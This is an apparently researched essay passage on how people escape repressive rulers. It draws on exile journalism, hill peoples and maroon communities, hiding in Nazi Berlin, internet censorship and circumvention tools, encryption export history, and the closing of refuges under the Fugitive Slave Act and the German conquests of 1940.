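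The yearly changes are also hard to interpret. Freedom House had earlier reported 160 incidents in 2024 and 1,219 since 2014. Adding 2025's incidents gives 1,345, which is 30 fewer than the new total, so the researchers evidently added older cases. The figure for 2025 may grow in the same way. A single event can also greatly affect a year's count. Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China in February 2025, and if each man counts as one incident, they make up almost a third of the year's total.

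Schenkkan (2025), in *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression*, warns that authoritarian governments are targeting exiles in more places than ever. Six governments appeared on Freedom House's list for the first time in 2025, which is better evidence of this spread than the yearly count. More than half of that year's incidents took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where governments helped one another, as South American dictatorships did in Operation Condor in the 1970s.

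### Do threats silence exiles?

Most exiles are very unlikely to be physically attacked, but a ruler can frighten thousands by killing one critic. The sociologist Dana Moss interviewed Libyan and Syrian activists in Britain and the United States about the years around the 2011 Arab Spring. Before the uprisings, most people had kept quiet, even in London, because they feared informers and reprisals against their relatives. Many began to speak openly once their relatives had fled or joined the revolt, or once the regime was killing people whether or not they had offended it. Threats against relatives therefore seem to work only while exiles can protect them by staying silent.

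Living in a safe country helps protect exiles but doesn't guarantee their safety. In October 2025 French police moved a Russian campaigner from one safe house to another until they could arrest the people suspected of plotting to kill him. Few exiles get that much help. In 2023 threats to its staff led Iran International to close its London studio for several months and broadcast from Washington, and the next year attackers stabbed one of its presenters outside his London home. A Reporters Without Borders study, summarised by JX Fund, found that Russian journalists in Germany face surveillance, pressure on their relatives and suspected poisonings.

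A host can also give in to a polite complaint. In August 2026 the city legislature of Buenos Aires cancelled the venue for a human rights conference after China's ambassador objected to exiled Uyghur speakers. Pousadela (2026), who took part, reports in *Transnational Repression* that the conference went ahead anyway.

Many exiled journalists keep working despite threats, but those who have quietly stopped are harder to find and interview. Russian outlets may have lost more people to layoffs and exhaustion than to fear.

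### The exiles who lost

Historians of exile tend to focus on the exiles who later won power. *Iskra* is famous because Lenin, one of its editors, came to rule Russia. *Osvobozhdenie* (Liberation), a liberal magazine published in Stuttgart and then Paris from 1902 to 1905, was also smuggled to many Russian readers. Pavel Milyukov, one of its contributors, became foreign minister in 1917 but held the post for only about two months. If the liberals had stayed in power, historians might now credit their magazine with preparing the revolution.

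Suppose exiles start a hundred newspapers, and five of the movements behind them eventually take power. Each of those five may have had clever smugglers and a determined editor, but most of the other 95 may have had them too. Someone who studies only the five may therefore conclude, without good grounds, that these bring success.

Many exile movements had talent and money and still failed. The Hungarian leader Lajos Kossuth drew enormous crowds in Britain and the United States after Russian and Austrian troops crushed Hungary's revolution in 1849, but no government went to war for him. More than a million people left Russia after the Bolsheviks took power, and they published many newspapers in Paris and Berlin. The Soviet secret police set up a fake underground movement to lure some of them back, and in the 1930s kidnapped two of their generals in Paris. Cuban exiles have had a base in Florida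 and American support since 1959, but they have not brought down the government in Havana.

Exiles seem to do best when they can exploit a crisis at home. They can't usually create one, but they can keep a newspaper, an organisation or an idea alive until one comes. They may die before it does. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that older people like him might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, but the tsar abdicated less than two months later.

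## Can people hide from a ruler without leaving the territory?

Exiles need another country to take them in. Many people with nowhere else to go have hidden inside their ruler's territory, in mountains, swamps or crowded cities. They had the best chance where rough ground slowed soldiers down and officials kept poor records. They also needed food that a tax collector or soldier would not find, and usually help from people who were not in hiding.

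Even a ruler who knows where fugitives live may leave them alone if it costs too much to fetch them. Suppose a hill village could pay 100 sacks of grain a year in tax, but the soldiers sent to collect it would eat 120 on the way. A ruler who only wants grain will keep his soldiers at home, but one who fears a rebellion or hates the villagers may send them anyway.

### Splitting up instead of submitting

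Where no state exists yet, people may be able to prevent one from forming by moving away from each other. Hirschman took this idea from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined two "savages" quarrelling over a meal. They exchange a few punches, the winner eats, and the loser leaves to find food elsewhere. If everyone can leave like this, groups stay small and no chief gains much power.

Hirschman found real cases of easy exit in the work of anthropologists. Mbuti bands in the central African rainforest moved camp about once a month, and people who had quarrelled could use the move to go separate ways. Among the Nuer of southern Sudan, a man could join another tribe by settling with it. Bands kept breaking up and re-forming, but the society as a whole stayed stateless for a long time. Hirschman thought the habit reinforced itself, because people who can walk away from a dispute have little reason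 to develop a political way of settling it.

This protected people from their own chiefs as long as there was spare land, but it protected them much less from outsiders. Hirschman admitted that the forest peoples had been no match for the centralised societies that arose elsewhere.

### The hills of Southeast Asia

In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James Scott (2009) argued that people had also used mobility to escape existing states. He wrote about Zomia, an upland region of 2.5 million square kilometres from central Vietnam to north-eastern India. Scott thought that many of its peoples were descended from people who had left the valleys, over some 2,000 years, to escape taxes, forced labour, slavery and war. Lowlanders often saw the hill peoples instead as primitive leftovers who had never learned to farm rice in the valleys.

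In his view, hill people farmed in a way that made them hard to tax. Many practised shifting cultivation, clearing a patch of forest, planting it for a while and then moving on. One farmer might grow sixty or more kinds of plant, ripening at different times. Cassava and other root crops can stay in the ground for up to two years, so there is no granary to plunder, and soldiers have to dig them up one by one. For this reason, many Burmese peasants secretly grew sweet potatoes in the 1980s, despite a ban by the military government. The Jakun of Malaya, who hid from the Japanese army during the Second World War, ate their roosters so that the crowing would not give them away.

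Hill people could also organise themselves in ways that frustrated a would-be ruler. Some Kachin villages in northern Burma had no hereditary chief, and their headmen could not make anyone obey. A British official found such villages much harder to pass through than those with a friendly chief, because he had nobody to make a deal with. Scott thought families more often founded these villages by leaving an overbearing chief than by overthrowing one.

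Scott also believed that the hills restrained valley kings. Southeast Asia had only about 5.5 people per square kilometre in 1600, compared with roughly 35 in India and China, so an unhappy farmer could find land elsewhere. "The more a state pressed its subjects, the fewer subjects it had," he wrote. But his evidence suggests that kings often responded to a shortage of people by capturing more. He thought most subjects of the early states were probably slaves, captives or their descendants. This fits Domar's argument that plentiful land gives the powerful a reason to take away other people's freedom. The risk of losing farmers did not stop the Burmese king Bodawpaya from demanding more taxes and labour in the early nineteenth century, and so many fled that officials recorded large areas of abandoned fields.

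Scott wrote that his analysis made no sense for Southeast Asia after about 1950, because railways, all-weather roads, telephones and aircraft had let governments reach the hills, where they also settled loyal lowlanders. This happened long before AI surveillance. The date is approximate, as the sweet potato example shows, but hiding had become much harder. Scott mentions Karen refugees who scattered into tiny groups to escape the Burmese army, and says people can live like that only for a short time.

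### Did people really flee to the hills?

Scott's book was popular with general readers and with scholars of other regions, but many historians of Southeast Asia doubted it. In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia*, Victor Lieberman (2010) found no Burmese-language sources in the book's notes. He also found little evidence that large numbers of people had moved from the lowlands to the hills, except perhaps in central Vietnam. The farmers who fled Bodawpaya, for example, may have gone to another part of the lowlands.

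Fugitives try not to leave records, so a lack of records doesn't prove that people didn't flee. However, Lieberman points out that Burmese officials wrote detailed reports about people who moved without permission. Many hill peoples had come from China, some as late as the second half of the nineteenth century. This weakens Scott's account of Burma and Thailand more than his general argument, because he believed that most hill peoples had been avoiding the Chinese state.

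Borneo is harder to explain with James Scott's argument that Zomia's highlanders lived as they did to evade lowland states. According to Understanding Society's *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), Lieberman argued that Borneo's highlanders also practised shifting cultivation and spoke many different languages, although no lowland state was preying on them. Cassava is hard to tax whether a farmer plants it to avoid taxes or because it grows well on a hillside, so the crop alone doesn't show that the farmer was hiding.

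Mountains do not always keep states out, either. *Do mountains kill states* (Leadbetter and Sastrawan, 2023) describes Mahendraparvata, an early city of the Khmer empire in the Kulen mountains of Cambodia. Laser scans from the air have revealed its temples, canals and reservoirs under the forest. The Kulen mountains are outside Scott's Zomia, so this doesn't refute him directly, but it shows that a state could begin in the highlands.

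Many hill people also wanted goods from the lowlands. *Zomian or zombies* (2010) argues that they cooperated with lowland states more often than they opposed them. In north-eastern India, Wouters found that hill people depended on the plains for resources they could not easily do without. Scott knew that hill people traded with the lowlands, but if they needed that trade to live, a lowland ruler could put pressure on them without entering the hills.

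The hills probably protected the people who lived in them from tax collectors and conscription, whatever had brought them there. It is much less certain how many people went there to escape a lowland king.

### Communities of escaped slaves

People who had escaped from slavery founded maroon communities in much of the Americas, usually in swamps, thick forest or rough mountains. Scott notes that maroons favoured places with a single path in, which they could watch and block with thorns and traps. Most of these communities also traded with or raided nearby settlements, so they were never completely cut off.

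Palmares, in north-eastern Brazil, was the most famous community of people who had escaped slavery. It was a group of settlements that began around 1605, and estimates at the time put its population between 11,000 and 30,000, according to Cultural Survival. In 1678, after colonial troops had destroyed its main villages, its leader Gana Zumba made peace. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Original documents reveal new aspects of the history of Palmares* describes the terms, as reconstructed by the historian Silvia Lara. People born in Palmares would be free and receive land at a place called Cucaú, but Gana Zumba had to hand over everyone born elsewhere, so many of those who had escaped would go back to slavery.

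The agreement lasted less than two years. An assassin killed Gana Zumba, and colonial troops destroyed Cucaú and enslaved the people they had promised to leave free. Others had rejected the deal and followed a leader called Zumbi into the mountains. Troops destroyed their base in 1694 and killed Zumbi the next year, though a last settlement held out until 1714.

The Jamaican maroons got a more lasting agreement. When England took the island from Spain in 1655, many of the Spaniards' slaves freed themselves and fought the English from the mountains. Runaways from English plantations later formed communities there too. By the 1730s the maroons were keeping planters out of fertile land in the north, and the colonial government had given up hope of defeating them (Sivapragasam 2018, *After the Treaties*). The government made peace with the western maroons in 1739 and the eastern maroons in 1740.

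The western treaty, the *Articles of Pacification with the Maroons of Trelawney Town*, recognised the freedom of the maroon leader Cudjoe and his people and gave them 1,500 acres. It allowed them to sell their crops and allowed Cudjoe to punish his followers, though not with death. Runaways who had joined within the last two years could return to their owners with a pardon or remain under Cudjoe.

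In return, the maroons had to help put down slave rebellions and send back anyone who ran away in future. The colony's assembly paid them 30 shillings for each person they returned. The maroons also had to cut wide roads from their town to neighbouring parishes and let two white men live among them. So they gave up some of the isolation that had protected them, and people still enslaved lost a possible refuge.

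Sivapragasam found that Jamaica's maroons were good at suppressing revolts but often poor at catching runaways, who went on forming new communities in the forest. Even so, the peace helped planters expand into land that the fighting had kept them from settling. The maroon towns had probably never held more than a tiny share of the island's black population. A 1749 count found fewer than 700 people in them, when the island had more than 100,000 slaves.

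The largest town, Trelawny Town, went to war again in 1795 after a dispute over land, and some of its fighters helped runaways escape. The town's maroons surrendered the following year. The British deported almost 600 of them to Nova Scotia, according to Black Agenda Report, and they later moved to Sierra Leone. No other maroon town joined Trelawny Town, and the maroons of Accompong Town fought for the government.

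Fugitives from slavery lived in the Great Dismal Swamp, on the border between Virginia and North Carolina, from about 1700 until the Civil War ended slavery in the 1860s. They built huts on patches of dry ground, and some cut wooden shingles for enslaved lumber workers in exchange for food. Nobody counted them, and the historian Herbert Aptheker's 1939 estimate of about 2,000 people is little more than an informed guess. By comparison, Virginia alone had nearly half a million slaves in 1860.

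### How slaveholders responded

Slaveholders who feared losing people could treat them better or guard them more closely. The historian Michael Kennedy found closer guarding in the Mid-Atlantic colonies of North America, where two wars in the second half of the eighteenth century gave slaves and indentured servants unusual chances to escape. From the mid-1750s, masters commonly responded with tighter control and harsher punishments, especially for trying to run away. These measures made more people flee.

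Kennedy's finding covers one region in wartime, so it may not apply to all slaveholders. Some people who hid in the woods for a few days, especially at harvest time, negotiated lighter punishment before they returned. But these were concessions to individuals, and the law generally became harsher. In 1741, for example, the Portuguese crown ordered officials in Brazil to brand captured maroons with an F, for *fugitivo*.

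Pursuit was also worth more to a slaveholder than to the king who wanted grain from a hill village. A captured runaway could work for decades or be sold for a high price, and a public whipping might frighten others into staying. The Jamaican government made peace because pursuit had become too expensive, but only with people it had failed to catch, and it offered nothing to those on the plantations.

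### Hiding in a city

Fugitives could also hide among other people. Some American runaways headed for Canada, but others stayed in the slave states and tried to pass as free, as *Freedom Seekers* describes. Someone with a false name and a plausible story could go unnoticed in a town with many free black residents, if nobody there recognised them.

Hiding was much harder for Jews in wartime Berlin, because the German state kept detailed records of where people lived and rationed their food. About 70,000 Jews remained in the city when deportations began in October 1941. Historians estimate that about 6,500 went into hiding, many of them in early 1943, when the police began seizing Jewish forced labourers at their factories. About 1,700 of them, roughly one in four, survived.

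They called themselves "U-boats", after the submarines. Few could stay in one hiding place until the war ended, so most kept moving between flats, sheds and summer cottages. Some spent their days riding trains or walking the streets so that neighbours wouldn't notice them. One person might need ten or more helpers over the years to provide beds, forged papers and food. Anyone without a ration card had to share somebody else's rations or buy on the black market. Allied bombing endangered them, but it also destroyed records, and some told officials that their papers had burned in an air raid and received new ones under a false name.

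Many of those who did not survive had been denounced by neighbours or stopped by police checking papers. The Gestapo, the secret police, also used Jewish informers known as "catchers". Stella Goldschlag, the best known of them, had grown up in Berlin and could recognise former schoolmates on the street. The Gestapo had promised to spare her parents if she cooperated, but deported them anyway. Other people in hiding died of illness or in air raids.

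Hiding saved lives in Berlin, but it did not restrain the government. The Nazis wanted to kill the people they were hunting, so they kept searching even when the search cost more than it could bring in. The survivors also could not have lived in hiding indefinitely. They could come out in the spring of 1945 because a foreign army had captured the city.

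## Can the internet offer a way out of censorship?

People who can neither leave a country nor hide from its ruler may still be able to get words across the border. *Iskra* needed couriers for this, whereas a reader in Moscow can now use a phone. But the phone depends on cables and masts that the ruler can usually order switched off.

### How blocking works and how people get round it

Suppose she wants to read Meduza. Her phone looks up the site's numerical address, then sends a request through her internet provider to a server abroad. A censor can interfere at each step. The provider can give her a false address, or discard anything she sends to the real one. Equipment on the network can also read the site's name, which is usually sent unencrypted even when the page is encrypted, and break the connection. Some governments slow a site down until people give up.

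Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It hides what a user reads but not where her request is going, so it doesn't defeat blocking by itself. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the destination too. Her phone encrypts everything and sends it to a server in, say, the Netherlands, which fetches the page and passes it back. The censor can tell only that she has connected to a Dutch server. But whoever runs that server can see which sites she visits, so she has to trust them.

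Tor, a network of several thousand volunteer-run relays around the world, reduces the need for trust by sending her request through three relays in turn. The volunteer running the first relay can tell where the request came from but not which site she wants, while the one running the last can tell which site she wants but not who she is. Someone who could watch both ends of the connection might still link her to the site.

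Censors respond by blocking the addresses of known VPN servers and relays, or by learning to recognise their traffic. The tools' operators then move to new addresses or disguise the traffic as something ordinary. Heavy blocking can also hurt businesses the ruler wants to keep online. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it cut off millions of Amazon and Google addresses, disrupting unrelated companies. It gave up two years later. Like the mobile wealth Montesquieu described, this risk protects people less against a ruler who will accept economic damage.

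All these tools need a machine beyond the censor's reach and someone to pay for it. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory developed the method behind Tor, and the American government has long been one of Tor's largest funders. The Open Technology Fund, which depends on money from Congress, said in 2024 that monthly users of the VPNs it supported had more than quadrupled from about nine million, largely because of demand in Iran and Russia. In March 2025 the Trump administration tried to end the fund's grant, and the fund sued to keep it. Access to banned news in Russia can therefore depend on a budget dispute in the United States.

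### When strong encryption was a weapon

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer testing a billion keys a second could try all 1.1 trillion or so 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes. The same computer would need more than two years to try every 56-bit key, and hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

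Officials feared that encryption would create an "ungoverned space beyond the state's reach", as *A Milestone in Encryption Control* puts it. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case.

The White House proposed a compromise in 1993. Its Clipper Chip would give telephones strong encryption, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies that could combine the halves for an authorised wiretap. New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015) reports that only two of the 320 public comments were favourable. In 1994 a scientist at AT&T found a serious flaw in the design.

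The export rules also restricted speech. Showing encryption software to a foreigner counted as an export, even at a conference in the United States. Courts disagreed about whether this was constitutional, but in May 1999 a federal appeals court struck the rules down as a restraint on free speech. The rules were easy to evade because they did not cover printed books. In 1997 the makers of PGP printed its source code in bound volumes and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

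American companies complained that foreign rivals were already selling strong encryption. The government relaxed its export rules in stages, and in January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, wrote that the industry saw this as a victory. The government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

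This technical way out became legal largely through voice, as campaigners, companies and judges pressed a democratic government to change its rules. Foreign competition helped, since banning American exports couldn't keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. Zimmermann would have had much less chance against a government that controlled its courts.

### A data haven in the North Sea

A server might seem safer outside every country, not just the censor's. In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs tried this with a company called HavenCo. They put their servers on an anti-aircraft platform that Britain had built seven miles off the English coast in the Second World War. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. A British court acquitted him of firearms charges in 1968 because the platform lay outside British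 waters, but neither Britain nor the United States recognised it as a state.

HavenCo promised to store almost anything except material such as spam and child pornography. Its founders predicted that annual revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year. HavenCo ended up with about ten customers, most of them gambling sites, according to *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012).

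One reason was that Sealand could protect a computer but not its owner. A judge in Ohio could not seize a server on Sealand, but could jail an Ohio company's executives until they produced the emails stored on it. Gambling sites needed to take payments, so they set up companies in countries with banks and usually rented servers there too. HavenCo's one publicly confirmed customer, the Tibetan government in exile, later used a hosting company in Arkansas, where American free-speech law protected it well enough.

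Sealand also depended on the countries it claimed to be independent of. The company that ran its cable link to England went bankrupt, which caused a two-month outage. The backup satellite link for the entire data centre was about as fast as a good home connection. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a British rescue helicopter came to help.

HavenCo's customers escaped other governments but depended on the Bates family. In 2002 the family turned away a customer who wanted to stream films, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. That November they took over HavenCo. Ryan Lackey, one of its founders, said they shut him out within days and owed him $220,000, though Roy Bates's son Michael disputes his account. Lackey could hardly sue, because any court that could make Sealand pay would also have had power over its servers.

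Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much. He contrasts it with Iceland, which was strengthening its protections for journalists and had a parliament, a police force and voters who supported them. Data needs much the same refuge as an exiled editor, in a state that is strong enough to refuse foreign demands and has courts that can restrain its own rulers.

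### Shutting down the connection

A government can also cut the whole country off from the internet instead of searching for VPN servers. Iran did this during mass protests in January 2026, and the shutdown lasted several weeks, according to Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026). It imposed another from 28 February to 26 May. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) explains that traffic to and from Iran passes through gateways and companies the state controls, so officials need to give orders to only a few firms.

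Some Iranians still got through, with difficulty. One recalled turning on a VPN for a minute at a time, scrolling as far as the page would load, then turning the VPN off to save data. Some people have lines exempt from filtering, which Iranians call "white SIM cards". If officials and their allies can stay online, a shutdown harms the rulers less than everyone else.

Satellite internet avoids the gateways. Users of Starlink, which is owned by the American company SpaceX, connect through a small dish that communicates directly with satellites. On 30 September 2026 Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the government would have to cut off the country's electricity to stop people getting online in a crisis. A blackout would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, and dishes running on batteries might keep working. Digital Impact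 Lab therefore reads his statement mainly as an attempt to discourage people from buying dishes.

A few days later another Iranian official claimed that the government had disabled Starlink terminals during the January protests. InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026) mentions reports of serious disruption at the time, but also describes Starlink as one of the few ways people could still get online. The two officials' claims are hard to reconcile, because if Iran could reliably disable Starlink, it wouldn't need to consider cutting off the electricity.

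PressTV's *Starlink* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, says that Israel has admitted smuggling Starlink terminals into Iran, and calls the network a threat to national sovereignty. Foreign help can get people online, but it can also give their government an excuse to treat them as enemy agents. Starlink users also depend on a foreign company. In 2022, for example, SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, refused to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet.

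Russia has used more selective shutdowns. Since 2025 the authorities have repeatedly cut off mobile internet in many regions, saying that Ukrainian drones use it to navigate. They have also approved a list of services that can keep working during these cuts. A VPN is little use during such a cut, because the phone can't reach the VPN's server unless it is on the list, and it won't be. Russia has also put pressure on the companies that distribute VPNs, and in 2024 Apple removed many VPN apps from its Russian app store at the regulator's request.

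Governments without the engineers to build such controls can buy them. Documents leaked in 2025 showed that the Chinese company Geedge Networks had supplied filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The company had links to Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

### Do people want banned news?

Estimates of how many people use these tools are rough. In a 2025 survey by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, more than a third of Russians said they used a VPN at least occasionally. Two Iranians posting on X in September 2026 put the share of their country's internet users who use such tools at 75 and 83 per cent, but neither gave a source. The figures for China are older and much lower. About 3 per cent of internet users regularly bought such tools around 2010, and about 5 per cent of city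 dwellers got round the censorship in 2015.

China's low figures are surprising because the tools cost at most $25 a month, and some were free. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) investigated this with an experiment at two Beijing universities. They recruited 1,807 students in November 2015 and set aside 331 who already used such tools. They randomly gave about two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable tool that took less than a minute to set up. They also encouraged about two-thirds, chosen at random from students with and without the tool, to read foreign news during the first four months.

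Only 55 per cent of the 313 students who got the tool without encouragement activated it, whereas 86 per cent of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video site activated theirs within a week. Fewer than 5 per cent of the tool's active users regularly visited foreign news sites, or no more than about six of the original 313.

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about foreign news sites, which had no visible effect on what students read. Chen and Yang then ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find through the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Students who had activated the tool went from spending almost no time on the site to 5.6 minutes a week. Even paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. The students kept reading for more than a year after the payments stopped, and read more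 when the paper covered events that Chinese media had left out. At the end, about 23 per cent of students who had received both the tool and the encouragement paid to renew their subscription to the tool.

A few dollars would probably not have persuaded students who were seriously afraid. Most of them had also used the tool for pornography at least once, although they knew it logged their browsing. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had mainly underestimated how useful foreign news would be. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to know where to look. But these were elite students in 2015, when no Chinese law explicitly regulated VPN use. Russians, who can now be fined for searching for extremist material, have more reason to be afraid.

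Reading foreign news changed the students' views. Their trust in the Chinese government was 21 per cent lower than that of students without access, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University. In Hirschman's terms, the news also encouraged exit but not voice. The students were 64 per cent more likely to plan to study abroad, but they showed no greater inclination to protest.

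The news didn't spread far either. If a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang calculate that giving many more students free access would leave censorship intact, but that encouraging all of them to read foreign news could inform almost the whole student population. The calculation leaves out the response of the government, which would probably notice a campaign that large.

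Locke's protection by comparison therefore needs more than an open channel. East Germans could turn on West German television without setting out to find banned news, but the Beijing students had to want to look for it, and Chinese websites already gave them plenty to do.

### Can an online community replace a country?

Some people have hoped for much more from the internet than access to news. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and internet activist, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told governments that people online would form their own social contract.

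In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) argue that communities could use blockchains to keep public records and carry out agreements automatically, and that such communities could replace nation states. A blockchain is a shared record with copies on many computers, so it is hard for any one person to alter or destroy. They cite property records in Mexico, where until a few years ago a person could lose land because someone had bribed or threatened the one notary who held the record. If many computers held copies, bribing or threatening one notary would not be enough to change the record.

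A blockchain could protect an archive in this way, especially with copies in several countries. It would do much less to protect land. A thousand computers may record a woman as the owner of a farm, but if soldiers occupy the field, she can't plough it without their permission. Hope and Ludlow themselves point out that the owner of a gold mine needs electricity, communications, safe roads and fair courts. They suggest that private firms could supply many of these services, but those firms would also have to operate somewhere, and a ruler with an army could close them down.

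A programmer with foreign clients might take payment in cryptocurrency and hide some of her income from a greedy ruler, much as Montesquieu's merchants did with bills of exchange. The farmer can't do this, and even the programmer might not be able to for long, since the police could arrest her and demand the password.

The machines also have to be somewhere. The cryptocurrency Bitcoin relies on "miners", who use their computers to maintain its blockchain in return for new coins. When China cracked down on mining in 2021, the network lost about half of its computing power within weeks. It recovered by the end of the year because miners could ship their machines to countries such as Kazakhstan and the United States.

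## What happened when neighbouring refuges closed together?

Bitcoin miners could escape China's crackdown in 2021 because Kazakhstan and the United States had not joined it. No global sovereign has ever existed, so nobody has seen what happens when every country joins a crackdown. But in some regions, several refuges have closed at about the same time, either because one power conquered them or because governments agreed to return fugitives.

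Having many neighbours protects people much less if those neighbours tend to close together. Suppose a fugitive could flee to any of five countries, and each has a one-in-five chance of shutting her out. If the countries decide independently, the chance that all five are closed is one in 3,125. If they always act together, it is one in five.

### The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850

The American free states were never fully separate refuges, because the Constitution entitled slaveholders to reclaim people who fled to another state. But northern states punished kidnappers, and in 1842 the Supreme Court ruled that state officials did not have to help slaveholders. Several states then told their officials not to help. Pinsker (2018), in *After 1850*, explains that the existing federal law could not work without those officials.

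Congress turned to federal officials instead. Under the *Fugitive Slave Act*, a slaveholder could get a warrant or simply seize the woman he claimed, then take her before a federal commissioner. He needed sworn papers from his home state as evidence that she owed him labour and had escaped, and proof that she was the person described. The commissioner decided quickly and could not hear her testimony. If he approved the claim, no court could stop her removal. The slaveholder paid the commissioner $10 for approving a claim and $5 for rejecting it. The law's supporters said the higher fee covered extra paperwork. Anyone who hid her risked six months in prison, a $1,000 fine and another $1,000 in damages.

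These rules also endangered free people, who could not testify to their own identity. In December 1850 a commissioner in Philadelphia sent Adam Gibson to Maryland, where the slaveholder said Gibson was the wrong man.

In *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*, Wingert (2023) searched newspapers and court files for every federal fugitive slave hearing. He found hearings for 135 people. The authorities sent 107 of them, or 79 per cent, into slavery. The total of 332 cases that historians had long cited counted some people twice and included kidnappings outside the law. Between 1,000 and 3,000 people escaped each year, so the hearings returned at most about one in a hundred of them. Slave catchers seized others without any hearing.

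The law returned so few people partly because northerners obstructed it. Crowds freed some prisoners by force. Two-thirds of those arrested had lawyers, and in Indianapolis a commissioner gave one prisoner's lawyers nine weeks to prepare, then released the man. Most slaveholders decided that pursuing someone would cost about as much as the person would sell for, or more. Pinsker estimates that people who reached the free states were at least ten times as likely to stay free as to be caught. According to Wingert, slaveholders concluded that slavery would be safe only under "a central state that left no room for local dissent".

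Fear of the law spread much further than its enforcement. *The Negro Migration to Canada* (Landon, 1920) cites two well-informed contemporaries who thought 3,000 people had reached Canada within three months. In Rochester, New York, all but two of the 114 members of a Black Baptist church fled with their pastor.

Landon's total of 15,000 to 20,000 arrivals over the decade is probably too high. In *The Black Population of Canada West*, Wayne counted 17,053 Black people on the original 1861 census sheets for what is now Ontario. Allowing for people the census missed, he put the number at no more than about 23,000. More than 40 per cent of those counted were Canadian by birth. Using Wayne's work, Pinsker calculates that at most 6,500 to 8,500 people moved there from the United States in the 1850s. Most Black northerners stayed, and Ohio's Black population grew by almost half.

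Those who did go to Canada gained protection that Ohio could not give them. One slaveholder followed a 14-year-old girl to St. Catharines, Ontario, and brought two lawyers to demand her back. The missionary sheltering her had no duty to hand her over, and the slaveholder had no federal commissioner to turn to, so he went home without her.

### The German conquest of 1940

Conquest can close a refuge more thoroughly than a law can, because the government that admitted the fugitives can no longer protect them. Many Jews who left Nazi Germany went to neighbouring countries. A map in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Jewish emigration from Germany, 1933-1940* shows 38,000 going to France and 30,000 each to Belgium and the Netherlands. Germany conquered all three in the spring of 1940.

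More than 340,000 Jews left Germany and Austria under the Nazis, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Refugees*. Nearly 100,000 of them had found refuge in countries that Germany later conquered, and the Germans deported and killed the vast majority of those refugees. The German army could easily reach the same nearby countries that refugees could, though few refugees had much choice about where they went.

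For a while refugees could still leave through southern France, which Germany did not occupy at first. A refugee hoping to reach America needed an American immigration visa, a French exit visa, and Spanish and Portuguese transit visas, which she could get only after booking a ship from Lisbon. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Wartime Fate of the Passengers of the St. Louis* describes what happened to two families from that ship. The Seligmanns collected all their papers and landed in New York in December 1941. Julius Hermanns, a textile merchant, could not get his. In August 1942 the French authorities put him on a transport out of his camp, and the Germans then deported him to Auschwitz, where he died. The route through Spain and Portugal closed that year, as deportations from western Europe began.

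Neutral Switzerland admitted about 30,000 Jews but turned back about as many at the border.

### Denmark and the boats to Sweden

Germany also occupied Denmark in 1940, but until August 1943 it left the Danish government in charge of domestic affairs. That government refused to make Jews register or wear a star. It resigned rather than accept new German demands. The occupiers then planned to arrest the country's Jews on the night of 1 October, but a German official, Georg Duckwitz, leaked the date.

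Over about a month, fishermen and other Danes took some 7,200 Jews and 700 of their non-Jewish relatives across the strait to neutral Sweden, which let them in. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Denmark* estimates that about 120 Danish Jews died in the Holocaust. *From rescue to escape in 1943* (Bak, 2009) reports that 95 per cent of the community escaped. The Germans deported 472 people to the Theresienstadt camp, where 52 died.

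Sweden bordered Norway too, but far fewer Norwegian Jews survived. About 800 of the country's 1,700 Jews fled to Sweden, according to Yad Vashem's *Scandinavian Countries to the Rescue of Concentration Camp Prisoners*. The Germans sent some 800 others to Auschwitz, and only twelve survived.

Bak attributes much of the difference to how the Germans behaved in Denmark. Werner Best, who ran the occupation, wanted the Danes to keep cooperating and was content to drive the Jews out. More than 1,800 German policemen took part in the raid of 1 October, but Best ordered no more round-ups and left the strait without police patrols. German police caught none of the 600 to 700 illegal crossings at sea. Danes who helped risked at most three months in prison.

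Even so, a place in a boat usually cost between 500 and 2,000 kroner, or 250 to 1,000 hours' pay for an industrial worker. Families had to raise the money within days.

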